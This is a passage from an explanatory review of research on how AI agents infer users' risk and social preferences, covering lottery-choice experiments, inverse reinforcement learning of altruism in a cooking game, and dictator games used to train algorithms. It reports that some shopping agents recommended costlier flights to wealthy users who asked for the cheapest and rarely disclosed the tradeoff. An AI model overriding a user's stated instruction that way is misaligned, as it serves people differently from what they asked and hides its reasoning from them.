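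All of these customers chose without error. Real people misread prices and change their minds, which makes a small d harder still to detect.

### Past choices or written instructions

A real user could also tell the system what she wants. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared stated instructions with observed choices in an online experiment that 296 people in the United States completed. Each person made 13 choices, each between two lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on her behalf. She had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at her choices as she did. Next she decided whether an agent should receive her choices or her instructions. Finally, she made 13 new, similar choices, which Ellis and Huang used to score the agents.

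People made their choices for small amounts of real money. The computer picked one decision to determine each person's bonus, either from her own new choices or from those an agent had made for her. People earned about $12 on average, including a fixed $5. Ellis and Huang excluded six people whose instructions were useless and 23 who had pasted in text, which left 267.

They used Claude Opus 4.5 in the experiment and later repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4. The table shows how often the agent picked the same lottery as the person.

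| What the agent received | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The person's 13 choices | 74% | 74% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% | 72% |
| Instructions that the same model wrote from the choices | 73% | 71% |
| The person's choices and her instructions | 72% | 74% |

Past choices were the better source, but only slightly. With Claude Opus 4.5, the advantage was less than half a decision out of 13. Guessing would have matched 50 percent of the choices. A simple equation with a ρ and a noise parameter for each person, and no term for disappointment aversion, matched 75 percent, so the language model had no measurable advantage over an ordinary fitted model.

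The gap seems to be wider for people whose choices break the rules of expected utility, the standard theory in which a person multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. One set of questions offered a choice between $3 for sure and an 80 percent chance of $4, and another choice between a 25 percent chance of $3 and a 20 percent chance of $4. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so under the theory anyone who prefers the $3 option in one pair should prefer it in the other. But many people choose the sure $3 in the first pair and the 20 percent chance of $4 in the second. Disappointment aversion can explain this. To someone who counts the chance of getting nothing double, the options in the first pair are worth $3 and $2.67, and those in the second are worth $0.43 and $0.44.

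Three quarters of the participants made at least one reversal of this general kind. Ellis and Huang estimate that the two agents did about equally well for people who made none, with match rates of 78 percent from choices and 77 percent from instructions. For people who made all four possible reversals, the rates were 67 and 61 percent. The increase in the gap is only marginally significant, but it makes sense, because a person can easily write that she likes safe bets and may not notice that she likes them only when one option is nearly certain.

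Ellis and Huang conclude that people struggle to put their preferences into words. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a person's earlier choices from her own instructions, it matched only 70 percent of them. When Claude wrote the instructions itself from those choices, it matched 80 percent. Its instructions were more than six times as long, averaging about 1,550 characters.

Poor wording can explain those ten points but not all of the remaining 20, because some of a person's behaviour may be too erratic for any description to capture. The result also depends on who writes the instructions. Those written by GPT-5.4 were no better than people's own, but GPT-5.4 matched 74 percent of the new choices when it used Claude's instructions.

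### What people believed about the two sources

Most participants (61 percent) gave the agent their choices, and the rest gave it their instructions. Ellis and Huang also paid people for correctly guessing how many of the 13 new choices each agent would match. About 82 percent had picked the source they expected to do at least as well as the other, so most were trying to pick the more accurate agent.

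People who handed over their instructions expected them, on average, to work better than their choices, but the choices would have worked better. People who handed over their choices were right that these would work better, but greatly overestimated the difference. Overall, 36 percent of people picked the agent that did worse for them, including nearly half of those who handed over their instructions. That group had also written less informative instructions than the others.

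When people explained their decision, 76 percent mentioned what the AI could do and only 49 percent mentioned how well they had expressed themselves. People tend to trust instructions they have just written, and without seeing the agent's predictions they have no way to discover what they left out.

When given both the instructions and the choices, Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse than with the choices alone. The two sources pointed to different lotteries in 26 percent of cases. In those cases, Claude followed the instructions about two thirds of the time, although the choices were the better guide, while GPT-5.4 followed the choices 60 percent of the time. Ellis and Huang suggest that Claude favored the instructions because Anthropic trains it to give priority to a user's stated goals, but their experiment does not test that explanation.

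Following the instructions was not obviously a mistake, either. Ellis and Huang score an agent by whether it predicts the person's next choice, which is reasonable for small gambles, where people have little reason to say one thing and do another. But someone who writes "don't let me gamble" and then gambles may want the agent to stick to what she wrote, which a match rate would count as an error.

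The participants also knew from the start that their first 13 choices would go to an AI agent. Because all of them knew this, the experiment could not show whether it changed how they chose.

### Guessing preferences from a person's wealth

A personal agent usually has much more information about its user than 13 choices, and some of that information is poor evidence of what she wants. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay et al., 2026) tested 13 models as shopping assistants for 32 invented users. The users made the same requests but differed in their finances, jobs, health, recent life events and neighbourhoods. Each agent could look up these details and search a fixed list of 200 options before recommending five. Flights from Denver to Chicago, health insurance, and doctoral programmes in computer science had separate lists.

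Most models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. With Claude Opus 4.8, the average recommended flight cost $198 more for a wealthy user than for a poor one, and the average insurance plan cost $284 more per month. The gap for flights was $177 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $107 with GPT-5, but only $13 with GPT-5-nano.

These gaps are not necessarily bad for the user. Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge that a wealthy traveller who asks for "a flight" may well be glad of a better seat. But the agents had no record of her past purchases, so they used her wealth as a substitute for her preferences.

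The gap is harder to defend when the user asks for the cheapest flight. Priyanshu and colleagues report that, in this case, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones, a gap of $208. The gap was $21 with GPT-5 and $20 with Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 reacted most strongly to wealth overall but largely followed this instruction; of the three models, only Gemini 2.5 Flash seriously failed to. The agents rarely mentioned that they had weighed anything against the price.

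When users asked for a flight under $200 instead of the "cheapest" one, the gap nearly disappeared for most of the capable models, though again not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Priyanshu and colleagues think that a model may read "cheapest" as cheap for someone with the user's income, whereas a price limit can't be read that way.

Hiding the user's finances also reduced the flight gap, from $198 to $4 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from $177 to $17 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hiding her job made both gaps slightly larger. The agents could also infer her wealth from her inbox. Opus 4.8 produced a gap of $248 after reading two emails, but only $59 when it could read all ten. With the two-email limit, Gemini 2.5 Flash opened the two financial emails first in 97 percent of trials, and later emails may have weakened the effect of the first ones.

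All the users were fictional, either clearly rich or clearly poor, and each made a single request. Real inboxes are messier, and a real user could object and ask again. Still, the experiment shows that more personal information can make an agent depart from a preference the user plainly stated.

Personal details are also a weak basis for predicting attitudes to risk. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) reports a test in which ChatGPT 4o and o1-mini received only demographic information about survey participants in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing. Both models predicted more cautious lottery choices than the participants made, although o1-mini's predictions were closer.

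### Choices that affect other people

The procedure of Kim and colleagues would carry over fairly directly to social preferences, which they name as a possible extension. Researchers could simulate a dictator with a known α and β, show a language model her past splits, and compare its recommendations with what she would choose. The equations are also similar, because disappointment aversion changes the weight on a payoff according to whether it is the better or worse of two outcomes, and α and β change the weight on the other person's payoff according to who has more.

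That similarity is some reason for concern about GPT-5. If it treats a customer as though d were zero, it might also miss a change in someone's generosity when she falls behind. Kim and colleagues did not test this, and Claude Opus 4.1's results suggest that not every model would fail this way.

The comparison between choices and instructions is less likely to carry over to social preferences. Ellis and Huang chose lotteries partly because they involve little social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a person look good. Dividing money invites this bias, since a dictator might instruct an agent to "be fair" and then keep most of it herself. If she could end up with either share, she might also divide the money more evenly out of caution about her own payoff, which could look like fairness.

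Work on language models and social preferences has often modeled groups. *General Social Agents* (2025) compares AI agents with the people who played Charness and Rabin's dictator games. Unadjusted agents chose the same side in nearly every game, while people were much more divided. The researchers also tuned agents with parameters for efficiency, self-interest and dislike of inequality. Agents that together reproduce the division in a population could still be wrong about any one person in it, so modeling a population is a different task from learning one person's preferences.

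Neither Kim and colleagues nor Ellis and Huang asked anyone to take risks with another person's money. A customer who would gamble her own bonus on a coin toss might refuse to gamble her sister's savings, and a system could not predict that refusal from the ρ it learned from her choices about the bonus.

The people affected may also object to the system itself. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants rated how appropriate each of 11 possible splits in a dictator game would be. They considered the same split the most appropriate whether a person or a language model made it, but they rated eight of the 11 splits as less appropriate when the model made them. People could therefore disapprove more of an agent than of its user, even if the agent divides money exactly as she would have.

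## Inferring altruism from behaviour over time

In a dictator game, the chooser is told the consequences of each option. Helping someone in daily life usually takes a series of actions, most of which achieve nothing by themselves. A cook who carries an onion to her neighbour takes several steps before he benefits, and she gives up the soup she could have made in the meantime. To learn how much she cares about him, an observer has to work out what her actions were leading to and what else she could have done with the time.

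Inverse reinforcement learning uses a sequence of actions to infer the reward that the actor seems to be pursuing. Reward plays the same part as utility did in the earlier games, except that it builds up step by step and the actor cares about the total. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward and the software learns how to act. Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) described three algorithms for solving it when the observed behaviour is optimal.

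### From actions to a weight on the other person

Suppose two cooks work in neighbouring kitchens, and each onion that a cook puts in her own pot earns her 3 points. The cook we are watching has 12 seconds left. A trip to her pot takes 4 seconds, so she can still earn 9 points. Her neighbour's onions are a long way from his stove, and if she carries an onion to the hatch between the kitchens, he saves enough walking to earn 6 extra points. To do this, she gives up one trip to her pot in a kitchen where the hatch is near, or two where it is far away.

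The observer records the state at each moment (where she is, what she is holding, how much time is left) and the action she takes. He then supposes that her reward is her own gain plus w times the other's gain. If w is 0 she is selfish, and if it is 1 she cares about his points as much as her own. (When she is ahead, w equals β/(1 − β) in the earlier notation.)

For each candidate w, the observer works out the value of every action by looking ahead. A step towards the hatch earns no immediate reward, so its value is the total reward that follows from it. The random utility model then turns these values into probabilities, here with σ = 0.5.

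| | w = 0 | w = 0.75 | w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of cooking on | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Value of helping, near hatch | 6 | 10.5 | 15 |
| Value of helping, far hatch | 3 | 7.5 | 12 |
| Probability that she helps, near hatch | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Probability that she helps, far hatch | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| Probability that she helps only when the hatch is near | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

If she helps in the first kitchen and keeps cooking in the second, her behaviour is about 2.7 times as likely under a w of 0.75 as under either alternative.

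Real applications have more unknowns than w. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) treats the reward as a weighted sum of known features of the situation. The two cooks' gains are a simple case with two features. With more features, more combinations of weights fit the same behaviour. Ng and Russell had already called this a key issue. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal. They suggested choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) instead combined prior knowledge with the observed actions to give each possible reward a probability, which at least shows how uncertain the reward remains.

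### Altruism in an online cooking game

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, applied the method to real people. They argue that an AI system should learn the values of the community it works in, much as a child does, instead of following one moral code everywhere. To test whether this is possible, they recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino. Earlier research had described Latinos in the US as more collectivist on average, so the researchers expected the Latino participants to help more.

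The participants played a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a commercial video game in which chefs prepare meals against the clock. Each player had a separate kitchen and earned 10 points for every three-onion soup delivered within 60 seconds. The left player had onions close to the stove, while the right player had to walk much further for them. The left player could put an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the kitchens, which took time and earned them no points. The other player was always a computer program, though participants did not know this. When the program played on the right, it called for help every time it passed the bridge empty-handed.

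In the first round, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The difference is statistically clear, but it is less than half the standard deviation within either group, so a system could infer little about how much a person shares from group membership alone.

The participants then swapped sides. The program on the left helped half of them and ignored the rest. When they returned to the left for a third round, those who had received help shared about twice as many onions per soup as before, while the others hardly changed. One minute of help therefore made about as much difference as the earlier gap between the two groups, which was no longer statistically significant in the later rounds. This looks more like reciprocity than a fixed taste for giving, and a single w can't represent it.

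Oliveira and colleagues trained the algorithm only on stretches of first-round play between picking up an onion and putting it down. Of these 2,958 stretches, 476 ended at the bridge. The algorithm starts with an arbitrary reward, trains a simulated cook to maximise it, and compares the situations the cook reaches with those people reached. If people were at the bridge more often than the cook, the algorithm raises the reward for being there and tries again.

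The reward depended on 18 numbers describing the game, such as the cook's position relative to the stove and whether the other player was holding an onion. The other player's score was not among them, so the learned reward is not own gain plus w times the other's gain. The nearest equivalent to w is the reward for the other player holding an onion. Relative to a reward of 1 for having onions in one's own pot, it was 0.27 for the agent trained on Latino participants and 0.08 for the agent trained on White participants. These two rewards differ by a factor of more than three, but the groups' rates of sharing differ by a factor of only 1.7. The rewards are useful for steering an agent, but they don't measure the size of a cultural difference.

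### Transfer to new kitchens and to money

Like a fitted utility function, a learned reward can be applied to new situations. Oliveira and colleagues tried theirs in six new kitchen layouts without further training. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more steps in two and about the same number in one. In all six, the agent trained on Latino participants' behaviour assigned sharing a higher value, relative to cooking, than the agent trained on White participants' behaviour.

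They also tested the agents on a problem about money. An agent starts with 5 units and another, poorer agent with 2. Both lose 1 or 2 units at every step. Every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the richer agent receives 5, 10 or 15 units and the poorer one receives 2. At each step the richer agent may give away one unit. On average it earns about 1.25 units per step and spends 1.2, so it has little to spare, while the poorer agent earns 0.25 and also spends 1.2. The agent trained on Latino participants donated more often, and both trained agents gave more when they were well off and the poorer agent had run out.

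This second transfer is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the researchers did the hard part themselves, which was recognising that money in one problem corresponds to onions in another. They changed "the other agent has an onion" to "the other agent has the resource" by hand, then carried over the values 0.27 and 0.08. An agent with a larger reward for the other agent having money will donate more. No participants played the donation game, so nobody knows whether Latino and White players would differ there. Oliveira and colleagues suggest testing this in future work and cite as a warning the finding that Maasai men in East Africa played a trust game differently when the experimenter framed it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

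The White and Latino participants also differed in gender and politics. About 78 percent of the White participants were women, compared with 52 percent of the Latino participants. The researchers report that gender and political leaning influenced behaviour too, but they sorted the training data only by ethnicity, so some of what the agents learned as culture may instead reflect these other differences. The stakes were also very low, because participants received the same payment however many soups they delivered.

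### Separating a person's own goals from care for others

A cook who likes delivering soup and a cook who delivers it to please her partner may behave exactly the same way. Oliveira and colleagues could largely avoid this problem because their game assigned each player a goal. Outside a game, an observer has to learn people's own goals and their concern for others at the same time.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, show that observing a person with different partners can separate their altruism from their intrinsic reward (what they want for themselves). In the model, each agent's total reward is its own intrinsic reward plus its altruism level times the average of its partners' intrinsic rewards. With two players, the altruism level is w.

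Suppose Ann often delivers soups when she works with Ben, who gains 1 from each delivery, and her behaviour implies that a delivery is worth 0.6 to her. She might gain 0.6 herself and put a weight w of 0 on Ben's gain, or gain 0.2 and have a w of 0.4. She might even gain 0.8 and slightly resent Ben, with a w of −0.2. Now suppose she works with Carl, who gains nothing from deliveries, and her behaviour implies that a delivery is worth only 0.2 to her. That 0.2 must be her own gain, so her w is 0.4.

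This argument requires knowing what Ben and Carl want, so the observer also has to watch them with other partners. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that an observer who sees each agent in two different groups can recover every altruism level exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant, as long as changing partners sufficiently changes the effects of the agent's actions. Three people can meet these conditions by working in each of the three possible pairs. If the observer sees only one group, intrinsic rewards remain ambiguous even if the observer already knows how altruistic everyone is.

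They tested the idea on simulated agents, measuring errors on a scale where random guessing scores 1. In randomly generated three-player games, their best method estimated altruism with an error of 0.024 with data from several groups and 0.352 with data from one. Another method did almost as well with one group (0.059) as with several (0.040), so the practical benefit of using several groups depends on the algorithm. In a small kitchen with three slightly hostile chefs, the best method's error fell from 0.076 with one group to 0.008 with several.

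The kitchen also showed what can go wrong when a system confuses the two. The researchers used the inferred rewards to build an AI partner and then raised its altruism level. When the rewards came from an existing method that used data from only one pair of chefs, raising the level did not help the human-like partner and sometimes left it worse off, because the AI was trying to satisfy wishes that the partner did not have. With the researchers' own method, the AI became more helpful as they raised the level, even though all the chefs it had learned from were selfish or hostile.

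Altruism is easier to infer from the behaviour of these simulated chefs than from that of people. The chefs knew what their colleagues wanted, were equally altruistic towards all of them, and made only random errors. A person who is fond of Ben and has quarrelled with Carl will not be equally altruistic towards both. Some participants became more generous after receiving help, which suggests that such differences are common.

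An observer also needs to know what counts as a gain for the other person, whether that is an onion in the hand, a point on the scoreboard or less walking. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues treat this as part of the learning problem. They represent each value as a separate component of the reward and a person's value system as the weights she puts on the components. Their system learns both, partly from comparisons between pairs of action sequences. In one of their two simulated cases, which involves choosing routes on a road network modelled on Shanghai's, the values are correlated, and this makes the weights harder to learn. Altruism is harder to infer for the same reason when helping someone is also pleasant or convenient.

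### One gift and several explanations

All of these methods assume that people are fairly good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward and a planner. The planner is everything that turns the reward into behaviour, including the person's foresight, biases and habits. The observer sees only the behaviour the two produce together.

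"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner (a procedure that turns a reward into behaviour) produces that behaviour from that reward. The proof needs only a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. More data cannot help identify the reward, since the proof already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

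Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. By this measure, some absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- She wants nothing, and behaves this way regardless.
- At every moment she wants to do exactly what she does, and she always succeeds.
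- At every moment she wants to avoid what she does, and she always fails.

Each needs a program that reproduces her behaviour, plus a few extra lines. No explanation can be much shorter, because running any planner on its reward must also reproduce her behaviour. A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. In one cited experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. An accurate planner would have to include the size of that effect and the reason it was larger for chocolate than for wine.

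The claim that sensible explanations are longer is a conjecture, supported by examples and by past failures to find a simple one. A stronger result is that reversing both the reward and the planner gives another explanation of about the same length, in any programming language that can express a reversal briefly. Someone who wants a thing and pursues it well behaves just like someone who wants the opposite and pursues it as badly as possible, so we cannot tell which of the two a person wants by choosing the simpler explanation.

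In physics, such an ambiguity would matter less. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online essay about the paper, points out that if two theories always make the same predictions, no data will change their relative probability, and either will do for making predictions. A system that acts for someone has to do more than predict her. Suppose a cook puts an onion on the bridge when her neighbour calls for help:

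| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses | What a system acting for her should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | Soup for both of them | Weighs costs and benefits | Share, even if nobody will know |
| Looking good | Soup for herself and a good reputation | Weighs costs and benefits | Share when others will notice |
| Habit | Soup for herself | Answers calls without thinking | Keep the onion |
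| Reversal | Less soup for both of them | Does whatever serves her wishes worst | Throw the onion away |

The last explanation is implausible, but the other three describe people most of us have met. Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his is even better. She calls his bet, which she could do for either of two opposite goals. She may want to win the money and trust the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and trust his confidence as a sign that she will lose.

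### Ways to narrow the explanations

The usual solution is to assume, as in the random utility model, that people make only random errors. This rules out the reversal and works well if the assumption is roughly true, but it fails when people repeat the same mistake. For example, in the kitchen with the near hatch, a cook with a w of 0 might answer 70 percent of calls out of habit. The model in the first table would give her a w of about 0.78. Watching her for longer would make this estimate more precise without bringing it any closer to 0.

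Observing her in varied situations can expose the habit. With the hatch far away, a true altruist with a w of 0.78 would help only about 34 percent of the time, whereas a cook acting on reflex would still help 70 percent of the time. Giving her a way to help in secret would distinguish altruism from a concern for reputation. Oliveira and colleagues' six new layouts would have suited such a test, but only the trained agents used them. Even if the cook did help 34 percent of the time when the hatch was far away, a habit that weakens with distance would explain her behaviour just as well as altruism. That explanation looks contrived to us, but the data alone don't rule it out, so rejecting it is a judgement about how habits work.

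Another approach is to learn people's biases from data instead of guessing them in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues explore this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). One way is to watch people pursue a known goal, learn how they go wrong, and use that knowledge when the goal is unknown. Another is to start from a nearly rational planner and let it adapt to the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call an early version of this promising.

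Knowing a person's bias can even make her preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person keeps away from a hole whatever the rewards on either side, so her path doesn't show which reward is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. But the observer has to know that she is an optimist. An observer can learn a person's bias from situations where her goal is known, but such situations are hard to find for altruism. If an experimenter tells a cook to maximise her own score and the cook shares an onion, the cook may have made a mistake or may care about her neighbour. Counting it as a mistake assumes that the instruction replaced everything else she wanted.

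Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers need explicit normative assumptions. These are assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as a mistake, and observation alone cannot supply them. People evidently have some, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. For the cook, a designer might assume that sharing an onion her neighbour can't use is a mistake, or that what she does with time to think is better evidence than what she does in a rush. With either assumption, an observer could begin to separate habit from altruism. Asking her why she shared would help too, if the designer assumes that she knows her own motives and reports them honestly.

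It is hard to decide whose assumptions to use, because judgements about rationality vary between cultures and individuals, and a person's judgements about her own values can change with the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. The choice of assumptions matters for culturally attuned AI. Oliveira and colleagues learned a separate reward for each group but applied the same model of decision-making to both. If one group had answered calls for help more often out of politeness or habit, the algorithm would have recorded the difference as a stronger wish for the other player to have an onion.

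## People who split money knowing that it trains an algorithm

A cook who shares an onion helps her neighbour, but if an algorithm is learning from her choices, sharing may also affect how it treats people she will never meet. Klockmann and colleagues designed their Frankfurt experiment to test whether people choose more generously when what the algorithm learns has greater consequences.

### Five versions of the experiment

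In July and August 2020, 322 students took part in online sessions. Everyone first earned 1,200 points by searching grids of zeros and ones for a given sequence, so that the points felt like their own and nobody had earned more than anyone else. The computer then picked one student in each pair as the dictator, who made 30 choices between two options, X and Y. Option X always paid the dictator at least as much as option Y.

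The computer drew one of the 30 choices for payment, at one euro per 100 points. The random forest's decision for the pair counted as much toward earnings as that single choice. If the researchers had paid out all 30 choices, the algorithm's decision would have been too small a part of participants' earnings to affect their choices.

Each dictator played under one of five sets of rules, which Klockmann and colleagues call treatments.

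| Treatment | Dictators | Algorithm also decides for a future pair | Current pair earns money from that decision | Possible swap of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 34 | No | No | None |
| Externality | 34 | Yes | No | None |
| Offspring | 30 | Yes | Yes | None |
| Offspring Switch | 31 | Yes | Yes | In the money from the future pair |
| Switch | 32 | No | No | In the 31st decision |

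In the Baseline, the algorithm decided only for the pair it had learned from. In the Externality treatment, it would also decide for a successor pair in a later session, with half of its training data coming from the current dictator and half from the future one. This externality, or side effect on outsiders, did not change anyone's earnings in the current pair.

In the Offspring treatment, some time after the session, the current dictator received half of what the algorithm had given the future dictator, and the current receiver got half of what it had given the future receiver.

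Offspring Switch added a coin toss to this later payment. Half the time, the dictator received half of the future receiver's payoff, and the receiver received half of the future dictator's. The Switch treatment had no future pair, and the coin toss applied to the 31st decision. If the algorithm chose 760 for the dictator and 490 for the receiver, a dictator in Switch got either 760 or 490. In Offspring Switch, the same decision for the future pair would have added either 380 or 245 to the dictator's earnings.

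Klockmann and colleagues registered their predictions before collecting data. They expected dictators to be slightly less selfish, if anything, when they knew about a future pair, and more selfish when they could profit from it. They expected the possibility of a swap to make dictators less selfish.

### What the dictators chose

The table shows how often dictators chose X, first in all the games and then in the 18 where X paid the dictator more and Y paid the receiver more. It also gives α and β for the average dictator in each treatment, with standard errors in brackets. A standard error shows roughly how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance.

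| Treatment | X in all 30 games | X when interests conflict | α (when behind) | β (when ahead) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70.3% | 66.0% | 0.082 (0.048) | 0.395 (0.051) |
| Externality | 71.1% | 68.3% | 0.070 (0.054) | 0.341 (0.047) |
| Offspring | 73.0% | 73.0% | −0.041 (0.068) | 0.343 (0.051) |
| Offspring Switch | 58.7% | 48.4% | 0.246 (0.034) | 0.506 (0.033) |
| Switch | 63.9% | 58.2% | 0.123 (0.045) | 0.492 (0.046) |

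(The note under Klockmann and colleagues' own table of estimates reverses the two labels, but in their equation α is the weight when behind, as it is here.)

Neither telling dictators about a future pair nor giving them a stake in it measurably changed their choices. Klockmann and colleagues conclude that information alone does not make people feel responsible for what an algorithm learns, but the groups were too small to support such a firm conclusion. Individual dictators differed so much that samples of this size would reliably detect only a difference of about 11 percentage points or more. The information could have lowered the share of selfish choices by as much as 7 points, or raised it by almost 9, and still be consistent with the data.

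The coin toss had a much larger effect. Dictators in Offspring Switch took X about 14 percentage points less often than those in Offspring, and the two treatments' rules differed only in the possible swap. When researchers make many comparisons, a few will look significant by chance, so Klockmann and colleagues also applied stricter tests that correct for this. The difference between these two groups remained significant on all four measures in the table.

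Klockmann and colleagues are only partly accurate in describing the change as a larger share of egalitarian decisions. In the ten games where X had the smaller gap between the two people, dictators took X 82 percent of the time in Offspring and 68 percent in Offspring Switch, so here the coin toss moved them away from equality. Their choices followed the total more closely. When Y had the larger total, the share taking X fell from 56 to 27 percent. When X had the larger total, dictators in both treatments took it more than 90 percent of the time, although Y had the smaller gap in some of those games.

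### What a system would learn from each group

The change is large enough to reverse a decision. In the earlier example, the chooser could take 800 and leave the other person 200, or take 600 and leave 500, and the choice depended on whether β was above or below 0.4.

| | Baseline (β = 0.395) | Offspring Switch (β = 0.506) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of 800 and 200 | 563.0 | 496.4 |
| Value of 600 and 500 | 560.5 | 549.4 |
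| What the system picks | 800 and 200 | 600 and 500 |

A system trained on the Baseline group would keep the 800 points for its user, and one trained on the Offspring Switch group would give up 200 points so that the other person gets 300 more. But the Baseline estimate is close to 0.4, where the two options tie, and with a standard error of 0.051, the true β could easily be on either side. The Offspring Switch estimate is about three standard errors above 0.4.

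Both groups chose consistently enough for an algorithm to learn from them. The random forest correctly predicted 84 percent of the held-back choices in the Baseline and 78 percent in Offspring Switch. Always predicting X would have been correct for about 70 and 59 percent, respectively.

In the experiment itself, the change in training would have made little difference to what the algorithm did. The computer drew the 31st decision from six possible choices between two options, and option X had the larger total payoff in all six. The weights estimated from each of the five treatments also lead to X every time, so the average dictator's pair would have received the same payoffs whichever treatment's weights the algorithm had used. The dictators couldn't have known this from the instructions, which described the options only as the same type as before. Their high ratings of the 31st decision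 are still less impressive, though, because X was better for both people in three of the six possible decisions.

### How much of the change the incentives explain

A dictator who cares only about money should also choose differently when payoffs may be swapped. In the Switch treatment, she receives her own share of the choice drawn for payment and has an even chance of getting either share of the algorithm's decision. If the algorithm decides as she does, her average earnings from a split are:

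own payoff + ½ × (own payoff + other's payoff) = 1.5 × own payoff + 0.5 × other's payoff

A quarter of the weight falls on the other person's payoff, so an observer who ignored the swap would estimate both α and β at 0.25, although she cares about nobody. In Offspring Switch, the coin toss affects only the smaller later payment:

2 × own payoff + ¼ × (own payoff + other's payoff) = 2.25 × own payoff + 0.25 × other's payoff

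Here the weight is 0.1. Compared with Offspring, α rose by 0.287 and β by 0.163. Because both increases exceed 0.1, Klockmann and colleagues conclude that monetary incentives cannot explain the whole change.

Their calculation is for a purely selfish person, whereas the average dictator already put some weight on the receiver's payoff. The swap affects her differently, because if she is ahead, a swap leaves her behind. Her apparent weight when ahead in Offspring Switch should therefore be 0.9β + 0.1(1 − α), and her apparent weight when behind should be 0.9α + 0.1(1 − β), where α and β are her weights without a swap. In Switch, 0.75 and 0.25 replace 0.9 and 0.1. The weights estimated in the treatments without a swap then give these predictions:

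| Treatment | Weights without a swap taken from | α predicted | α observed | β predicted | β observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Baseline | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Offspring Switch | Offspring | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Offspring Switch | Baseline | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

In Switch, the change expected from incentives alone is slightly larger than the observed change, so there is no sign that dictators also became more generous. In Offspring Switch, the observed β is higher than predicted, but within the margin of error. The observed α is harder to attribute to incentives, especially when compared with Offspring. The Offspring group had the lowest α of the five, possibly by chance, and the gap shrinks by about half if the starting weights are taken from the Baseline.

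The incentive in Offspring Switch was probably even weaker than these figures imply. The extra money arrived later, and it depended on a decision for which the current dictator supplied only half of the training data.

However, an average can hide who changed. In 15 of the games, Y had the larger total. Offspring dictators took Y in about 6.5 of these and Offspring Switch dictators in about 11. If the Offspring group had consisted of two extreme types, 63 percent selfish and 37 percent always choosing the larger total, the selfish ones would have taken Y only in the three games where their own payoff was the same either way, and then only half the time. Adding the coin toss would lead them to take Y in six games, because at a weight of 0.1, giving the other person 380 more points is worth losing 40. The group's average would rise from 6.5 to about 9.4. In this mixture, incentives would explain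 more than half of the change but not all of it. Klockmann and colleagues didn't sort their dictators into types, as Bruhin and colleagues did in Zurich, and doing so would have been difficult with 30 people per treatment.

Anyone training a system on such choices would need to allow for the swap. The estimates of β are nearly identical in Switch (0.49) and Offspring Switch (0.51), but solving the formulas above for the underlying weights gives a β of about 0.30 in Switch and 0.48 in Offspring Switch. A system that ignored the coin toss would pick 600 and 500 for both groups, while one that allowed for it would pick 800 and 200 for the Switch group.

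### Caution that looks like fairness

Klockmann and colleagues compare the swap to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance. As *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* explains, Rawls argued that people would agree on fair principles for their society if they did not know their own status, race, gender, assets or abilities. The Frankfurt dictators faced much less uncertainty, because they knew their role and the exact odds of a swap. In Offspring Switch, 90 percent of a dictator's expected earnings still came from the dictator's side of the split.

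Choices behind a veil are hard to interpret because a person who might end up with either share has a selfish reason to want the shares to be similar. Suppose a system will split money between two people and then toss a coin to decide who gets which share. A woman who cares only about herself, and values each amount at its square root, compares two splits:

| | 800 and 200 | 550 and 400 |
|---|---|---|
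| Average payoff | 500 | 475 |
| Average of the square roots | 21.2 | 21.7 |
| Equivalent sure amount | 450 | 472 |

She takes 550 and 400, although it gives her fewer points on average, because its worst outcome is better. If an observer didn't know about the coin toss and assumed she would get the larger share, he would infer a β above 0.55. That would mean she values the other person's points more than her own, when in fact she puts no value on them.

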